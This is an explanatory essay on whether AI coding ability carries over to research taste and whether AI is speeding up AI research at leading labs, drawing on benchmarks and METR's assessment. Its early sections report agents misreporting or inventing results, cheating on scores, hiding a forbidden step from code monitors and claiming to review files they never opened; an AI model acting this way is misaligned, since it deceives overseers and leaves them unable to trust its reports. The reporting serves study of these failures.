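Weak coding skill explains very little of what went wrong in the CRUX study. The agents got the experiments running, and in an earlier CRUX project a similar agent with an older model built and released an iPhone app by itself. The graders objected to the agents' choice of data, reasoning and writing. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that no approach could work. That is a failure of judgement, although some of the study's authors would rather call it faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

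The failure to rebuild SDPO is harder to classify. Writing the code for a training method is ordinary programming, but a subtle mistake may make the method perform badly without causing a crash. The agent then has to work out why, as a team would with a disappointing version of sparse attention. Fable 5.1 gave up after a few bad results, even though researchers had already shown that the method worked. Better programming might have helped it find the fault, but so might more patience with an idea that was worth pursuing. Whether models can tell which ideas are worth pursuing is a separate question, which other researchers have tested directly.

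Dishonest reporting didn't cause the failures. If Sol had described its reruns openly, its method would still have achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. But misreporting makes successes less useful, because a person has to check every claim before building on it.

How often agents misreport varies a lot between studies. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in the final papers. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Monitors read the agents' code before approving it, and some agents tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitors. In InnovationEval, both models inflated their results.

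A score may help an agent make progress, but it may also lead it to cheat. The CRUX agents had no single number to inflate, and they fell back on honest but dull negative results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact, reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheat brazenly, and that it is hard to predict when they will.

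Agents also misreport when they have no score to raise. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers. Another model checked, among other things, whether the numbers in each follow-up matched the recorded results and whether the code did what the text said. Only 21 of the 135 follow-ups passed this integrity check, and none also passed the checks on completeness and scientific quality. A follow-up failed the integrity check if it failed any one criterion, so the other 114 were not necessarily fraudulent. With 20 independent criteria, for instance, a paper with a 90% chance of passing each would pass them all only 12% of the time.

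Coding agents also misreport their work on tasks simpler than research. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open all the files, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Agents that skipped files without saying so missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. An agent that writes excellent code may therefore still give an unreliable account of what it has done.

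Checking that account can take a lot of work. A single run at Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could lead people to believe a dangerous AI is safe even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues consider their ten problems comparatively safe to automate because they can test each fix on a benchmark. For a question like those in the CRUX study, an expert still has to read the paper and examine the experiments behind it.

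## Can AI models judge which research is worth doing?

Two researchers at an AI company write code equally well, and each has enough computing power for 20 experiments a month. One in ten of Ana's experiments turns up something useful, compared with one in five of Ben's, so he gets four useful results a month and she gets two. Ana would need twice as many chips to match him. The difference is research taste. Writing code faster wouldn't help Ana, because her chips are already busy.

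*TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and colleagues published in December 2025, divides research taste into two skills. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on. Tactical taste is choosing how to approach it, which includes designing experiments that can distinguish between two hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. AI models have done very well on some tests of taste and no better than guessing on others.

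### How researchers acquire taste

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut argues that people acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, whether their own or other people's. It builds up like a stock of capital. It also wears away, because people forget and because research moves on to areas where old intuitions no longer apply. *Research is exploration* makes the same argument and concludes that taste isn't a general ability that some people simply have. A simple equation captures the idea:

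$$\frac{dT}{dt} = sE - \delta T$$

*T* is a researcher's taste, *E* is the number of experiments they see each month, *s* is how much they learn from each one, and δ is how quickly taste goes out of date. If *E*, *s* and δ stay constant, taste settles at *sE*/δ. Seeing twice as many experiments eventually doubles it, unless faster research also makes taste go out of date twice as fast.

Sourbut doubts that thinking harder is much of a substitute. If a researcher comes up with more ideas and picks the most promising, each additional idea helps less than the one before. He allows that refining earlier ideas might work better.

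Excellent coding skill would help an AI get this experience if writing code is what holds experiments up. If the company is short of chips, its agents will finish the code sooner and then wait to run it. Faster coding also can't hurry every lesson, because evidence on whether an idea was good is sparse and comes long after the idea, as *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out. But it also argues that AI can speed up research without having taste, since agents that write code and run experiments give human researchers their results sooner. If Sourbut is right, getting results sooner should also improve the researchers' taste.

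AI has one big advantage here because a developer could train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, far more than a person could study. That would be the method route, though, because the model would learn from research, not from coding.

### Judging papers and proposals

*TastyBench* treats good taste as the ability to predict which papers other researchers will cite. Mahajan and colleagues collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for reasoning tasks. They ranked these by how quickly each gathered citations over its first 15 months. AI models then compared the papers in pairs, reading descriptions of their core ideas without the results, and picked the more promising idea.

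Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker models were all about equally bad at this. Longer descriptions didn't help much. Even when Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, the correlation between its ranking and the real one was only about 0.5. Citations are a crude measure, however, because a paper from a famous laboratory may get more of them regardless of how good its idea is.

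*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relies on expert opinion instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The AI model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

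Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by using the scores of the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. Those scores agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly.

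Some of the models' faults look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. The human figure of 77% therefore applies to relatively clear cases, and the models, unlike the researchers, couldn't discuss their answers. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so this test can't show whether a model's disagreement with the experts reflects poor judgment or something the experts missed.

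### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures results instead of opinions, by giving a model a fixed problem and testing how well it chooses experiments to solve it. The model, called the "Researcher", describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. That agent is always based on Claude Opus 4.8, so being a better programmer gives a Researcher little direct advantage.

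The eight tasks are secret, but a sample shows what they are like. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The resulting model's score counts every language equally, but there are about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher might test whether to repeat the Zulu pages several times, or how strictly to filter out spam. Each experiment counts toward a limit of 40 hours on one chip.

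Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip time the expert needed}}{\text{chip time the model needed}}$$

Both times are how long it took to reach the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes lower after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes lower after 40 hours and the expert passes that score after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

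Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 on seven tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused the eighth task. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including pay.

This is strong evidence that a model can beat experts at choosing experiments, at least on problems of this kind. But the multiplier measures only how quickly a model reaches the expert's level, and models have improved more at finding a good solution quickly than at finding a much better one. The multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

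Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found no component that was entirely new. Most of the submissions from stronger runs combined known techniques. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required new ideas.

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at recognizing when an improvement was due to luck. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

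Models also seem to do much better when they have a clear score to work toward. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and the data for checking progress, so the model had to build its own measure. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts never tried the messy versions, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

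### Decisions partway through a project

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares models with the company's own researchers. Anthropic looked through real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did next.

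Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair because it chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher went wrong on a fifth of decisions and made strong moves on the rest, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher on about 29% of all decisions.

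The 20% figure is also evidence that the judge, a copy of Claude, did not automatically favour Claude's suggestions, because it would then have chosen them more often.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, built a similar test from recorded outcomes. They searched thousands of records of agents at work for "decision forks", where an agent could have gone in two directions and the record shows which worked better. The model taking the test sees the work up to the fork and has to pick a direction. In one research task, agents had to repair a language model after someone had corrupted part of it. One agent retrained the damaged part and cut the model's prediction error from 10.5 to 7.4. Another multiplied the damaged part by various factors and only got the error down to 10.1.

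Of the 502 forks, 390 come from software engineering and 112 from AI research. Each question appears twice with the options swapped, and a model has to be right both times to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

Accuracy depended heavily on how soon the deciding evidence appeared. The 14 models averaged 62% when a decisive fact was visible before the fork, but 21%, no better than guessing, when only substantial later work could settle the question. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference. This fits Sourbut's doubts about thinking harder, although Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% on TASTE when it reasoned for longer.

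### Why the results disagree

These tests all claim to measure taste, but they ask for very different things:

| Test | What the model chooses | What decides the right answer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TastyBench* | The more promising of two papers | Citations over 15 months | Poor for every model |
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two project proposals | A researcher's preference | 60%; people an estimated 77% |
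| Pan and colleagues | One of two directions within a task | What happened when agents tried them | 59.7%; guessing gives 25% |
| Anthropic | The next step in a research session | A copy of Claude that saw the ending | 64% on detours |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A series of experiments | A measured score | 2.3 times an expert's efficiency |

The speed of feedback probably explains much of the disagreement. In TasteVal, a model that picks a poor experiment gets the result and can choose a better one next time. On TASTE, it has to judge a whole project in advance and gets no feedback on how the project would have gone. The decision forks support this explanation, because accuracy fell within a single test as the evidence moved further away. However, people may find the distant forks just as hard.

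Whether the answer comes from an expert or an experiment also matters. Experts disagree about proposals, so on TASTE a model may partly have to predict personal preference. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed to predict citations, which don't depend on any one person's opinion. The models in the citation test were almost a year older than Opus 5.5, so newer ones might do better.

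The best way to distinguish between these explanations would be to carry out the projects in TASTE and see whether the researchers or the models had predicted the results better. But the 92 pairs use 50 different proposals, modelled on projects from a four-month fellowship. At four months each, the projects would take one person almost 17 years.

### Has taste followed coding ability?

TASTE shows no sign that models got better at choosing research as their coding improved. If coding skill carried over to research taste, they should have. The models tested came out between October 2025 and August 2026, when AI progress in software was rapid, but all except Fable 5 scored within the range of chance, including recent ones such as Opus 5. A test with 92 pairs could miss a modest improvement, but not one that brought models close to the researchers' 77%.

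Taste in choosing experiments has improved much more. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their compute multipliers with Epoch AI's general capability index. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. This kind of taste has therefore risen with general ability, but the index covers much more than coding, so the comparison doesn't show that coding caused the improvement. Models have improved more slowly at predicting an experiment's score before it runs. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score will match the previous one) and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it around October 2030.

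Anthropic's figures also show coding and taste improving together. In the six months to May 2026, Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points to 76%. Its score for choosing a better next step than a researcher rose by 13 points over roughly the same period. The two scales aren't comparable, so these numbers don't show that taste improved more slowly.

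Pan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Across 11 models, taste scores had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was only 0.37 on the software engineering forks alone, which is surprising because those forks come from coding tasks similar to SWE-bench's. The top four models on SWE-bench were within 4 points of one another there but almost 11 points apart on taste. With only 11 models, however, these correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.89 for the overall correlation, and from –0.30 to 0.79 for the engineering forks.

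Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish transfer. The two-copy comparison could, but none of these studies tried it. TasteVal's split between Researcher and coder would make it fairly easy, because both copies could direct experiments through the same coding agent. If the copy with extra coding practice chose better experiments, that practice would have improved its taste.

Pan and colleagues showed that developers can train taste directly. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters on engineering forks, using explanations from a copy of the model that had been given the right answers. Its accuracy on forks from unfamiliar tasks rose from 30% to 48%. They then gave its choices as advice to an agent working on 41 coding tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 15% to 34%, close to the 39% it achieved with perfect advice.

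The advice was unusually well targeted because the forks came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, which had already revealed where an agent was likely to go wrong. The training also depended on many recorded attempts at each task. Agents can produce those quickly for a software bug, but for a choice between two research programmes, each attempt might take months.

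## Has AI progress sped up where AI writes most of the code?

Agents may lack research taste, but they already write most of the code at the leading AI companies. If the acceleration route works, those companies should be improving their models faster than they used to. This is hard to test because there is no otherwise identical company whose engineers still write all the code themselves. Analysts can only compare each company with its own past, when it also had fewer chips, fewer people and different training methods.

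### Who writes the code and who directs it

According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was a few percent before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. In its August risk report, Anthropic called Claude's share a "large majority", as Benzinga (2026) reported.

These figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided the company needed it. If an engineer asks for a change in one sentence and accepts the 200 lines Claude writes, all 200 count as Claude's.

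At Google DeepMind, AI also writes most of the production code. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Both can be true because the 88% can include changes that a person directed and AI wrote entirely.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its work AI directs, as well as how much of its code AI writes. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Engadget reported the main figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Subtracting Google's 88% from 100 gives 12%, but that isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because a person may still contribute to work that Claude leads.

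People are also struggling to keep up with what the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the company gets out of its agents.

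### Eight times the code

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

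Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably noticed the improvement, but there is no obvious reason it would make the next model more capable.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold increase still implies a lot. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he finds that every standard economic model he tried puts the speedup of Anthropic's researchers from coding agents at more than two. In one textbook model, a researcher keeps spending the same share of time, *s*, on code, and the speedup is:

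$$\text{speedup} = 8^{s}$$

Someone who spends a third of their time coding becomes twice as productive, and someone who spends half becomes 2.8 times as productive. But if Claude writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the speedups fall to 1.6 and 2 times. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree.

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain is very unlikely, because AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking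 or in meetings.

There are good reasons to distrust such polls. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) said AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey by Anthropic and found the results to be weak evidence because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing.

A randomized trial would be better, but trials have become hard to run. In METR's first one, from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, though the developers believed they were faster. METR started another trial with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that its results are unreliable, largely because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who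 benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate how useful it is.

All of these measure how fast people work. The acceleration route depends on whether the models improve faster, which researchers can measure separately.

### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives the clearest negative result. It concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that people remain involved even as AI takes over some components of the work. Faster coding may not shorten the end-to-end process much if experiments still have to wait for chips.

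Decrypt reports that Google based this on an internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more computing power and more investment by the organization. This is plausible, though the same explanation could fit almost any single model that beats the trend. If the next few models also score above the old trend, the explanation will be less convincing unless computing power keeps growing faster too.

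Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to say something different. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs increasing research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But the October report deserves more weight because it was based on an index, while the interview included no measure of how much AI contributed.

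### About twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

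METR relied publicly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. Epoch's index gives each model *m* a capability *C<sub>m</sub>* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>*, chosen so that the following curve fits the actual scores as well as possible:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here α<sub>b</sub> is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The pace of progress is how many points of *C* a company's best models gain each year. METR found that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

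A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the benchmarks, so this doesn't mean that the models became useful twice as fast. Benchmark scores also rise more slowly as they near 100%, so going from 95% to 97% on a single benchmark raises the estimated capability more than six times as much as going from 50% to 52%. A few lucky answers near the top can therefore change the estimate a lot. METR acknowledges that models are increasingly close to full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks.

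Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Overall, METR settled on a rate of about two and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks and called the connection with broader abilities uncertain.

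Unreleased models strengthen the case that progress has sped up. With public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this explanation fails once internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

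In the public version of an earlier report, from August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

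### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, enough by itself to bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure.

This is the weakest number in the assessment, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI are redacted. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

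*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump at Mythos Preview might also have come from the model having more computing power than the trend would predict, or from Anthropic tuning its models to its internal benchmarks. METR had access to data on the computing power used to train the models themselves, and is confident that faster growth in it didn't cause the acceleration.

But research also uses chips for experiments, and a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour *L*, human or AI, and on the computing power for experiments, *K*:

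$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic also doubles the chips for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling the labour alone would have made it about 1.46 (2<sup>0.55</sup>) times as fast, so AI would account for 46% of the increase instead of all of it. Tadepalli also gets a share below 50%.

The correction is fair, though it depends on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then in one sense AI caused the whole increase. But the increase still required the chips, so a company that can't get more of them shouldn't expect the same result from automating its code.

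Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that the speedup might come from better coding, from AI that is better at research, or from something else. An earlier version of the essay gives reinforcement learning as an example of another cause, since it made progress easier for a given amount of effort. Davidson notes that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup has to believe that research effort now produces more progress than expected. If a new training method is responsible, progress would have sped up even if people had written all the code.

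### OpenAI's prediction errors

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For this record, the text was OpenAI's own code. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, the loss over *N* tokens is:

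$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown if the company's computing power kept multiplying at the same rate. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the error that training can still remove, the first increase cuts that error from 1.00 to 0.80 and the second from 0.80 to 0.64.

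OpenAI has evidently changed how it trains its models or how much it spends on them. But nobody knows how a given fall in loss translates into useful work, so a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean capabilities are growing seven times faster. The recent period is also less than a year long. And the test text is code, where an AI company has the most reason to improve its data, so the loss on medical or legal text may have fallen much less.

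The record also doesn't show what caused the fall. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. This suggests that AI's biggest effect on pretraining is still to come, which is a slight reason to doubt that AI's own discoveries explain the fall so far.

### Comparing the three companies

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
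|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Internal capability index | Index of benchmark scores | Loss in predicting its own code |
| Recent pace compared with earlier | About the same | 1.9 times | About 7 times |
| Start of the faster period | None reported | October 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Role of AI | Parts of the work automated | Perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Not established |

The companies may really differ. Anthropic focused on coding agents early and has rebuilt much of its work around them, so it may get more from them than Google does. Google may also be short of something other than code, such as chips for experiments or people to review results.

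Part of the difference could also come from how progress was measured. An index built from other benchmarks could show steady progress for Google while AECI showed acceleration for Anthropic, even if the two companies' models had improved at the same rate. The result also depends on which models are included, as Anthropic's unreleased models show. Scoring both companies' models, including the internal ones, on the same benchmarks could test this, provided even the best models score well below the maximum. The closest available substitute is the figure of 1.4 for all developers, which lies between the two companies' results.

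It is also possible that neither company can tell yet whether progress has sped up. An index yields only a few new points a year, and a change of pace is hard to distinguish from one or two unusually good models. Google treated Argon as a good model with a known cause. METR had several models above the old line and eleven weeks to look for causes, so its conclusion is better supported. But the low end of its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is close to no acceleration.

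Google's result shows that having AI write most of the code doesn't guarantee faster progress. Anthropic's suggests that it can help a lot under the right conditions, which probably include a supply of chips for experiments.

### Automating tasks and making progress

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the researchers behind the CRUX study, predicted something like Google's result. In a September Substack note responding to Anthropic's chart of how much research AI leads, he argued that handing tasks to AI, automating them, automating the whole process and making faster progress are separate things, and that none guarantees the next.

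Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They still need engineers, they ship somewhat faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the essential but hard-to-formalize work between tasks. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

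He also worries that making researchers more productive may not speed up science. By most measures, he says, individual scientists have been producing more while science as a whole has slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone consults the same few models and ends up with similar ideas. And since real progress becomes clear only in retrospect, a company may maximize something easier to count.

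METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, partly answers this question. It measured how fast the models improved, rather than counting tasks or lines of code, and found that the pace at Anthropic had about doubled. If AI caused most of that increase, automating tasks did speed up progress in at least one company, even though people still did the work between those tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

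Narayanan's last point holds up better. A company could quickly raise its score on a benchmark index, which is easy to measure, while making slower progress on work without clear answers. He also predicted only that there would be no sudden break, and a doubling with people still in charge may not be one. The disagreement is mostly about what happens as people do a shrinking share of the work, which depends on how strongly better models speed up research.

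### What a speedup says about transfer

Anthropic's researchers could be making progress twice as fast even if AI's coding skill hasn't carried over to research taste, because agents get them their results sooner. One employee quoted by Anthropic said that humans have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

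Claude's largest gains in research also came on a task close to ordinary programming. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The goal and the measure are fixed in advance, so these gains show near transfer at most.

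However, the size of the speedup may imply that AI helps with more than code. Cotra reasons that a company improves its models partly by using more training compute and partly by finding better algorithms, and that AI has sped up only the algorithms. Let *c* be the yearly progress from compute and *a* the yearly progress from algorithms before the acceleration. For total progress to double while *c* stays the same, progress in algorithms has to speed up by a factor of:

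$$\frac{2(c + a) - c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

The factor is 2.5 if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 if it contributed equally. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. On the simple assumption that labour and chips for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or roughly six to nine times, if there are no extra chips. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then guesses about ten for today because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

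A sixfold increase is much more than automated coding seems able to provide. If implementation used to take half of a researcher's hours, making it instant would only double their speed. A sixfold increase would mean that AI was also helping to plan experiments and interpret results, or that researchers were making up for weaker choices by testing many more ideas.

But every step in this calculation adds uncertainty. If the pace rose 1.4-fold instead of twofold, and compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, labour would need to grow only about 3.2-fold under the same formula. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli supposes, the required growth in labour would be smaller still. Coding agents might then explain most of the speedup.

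A company could show what caused the speedup by publishing how many experiments it runs and what share of them lead to an improvement. If the number of experiments had doubled and the share had stayed the same, faster implementation would explain the speedup. If the share had also risen, people or models would have become better at choosing experiments, and the company could check which of them came up with the successful ideas. METR's public report gives no breakdown by stage of training or by experiment.

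The last step of the acceleration route, from faster AI research to AI that is better at medicine and law, is mostly unmeasured. AECI consists of well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether the models are also improving twice as fast at deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses or whether a client should settle a case.

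## How much transfer do intelligence-explosion scenarios need?

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story in which a leading AI company called OpenBrain automates its coding, then the rest of its research, and ends up with superintelligence. The progress from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which the writers thought was the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later.

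Coding comes first in the story, but its writers don't believe a superhuman coder would be superhuman at everything. They think an AI also needs research taste to take over AI research, and they have since built a mathematical model that treats taste as a separate skill. The story therefore still needs a source of taste and a way for an excellent AI researcher to become an excellent doctor or lawyer.

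### Coding first, then taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the group behind the story and has these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | So much of the coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for it |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, with the taste of the best human researcher |
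| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all mental work, at least as well as the top human experts |
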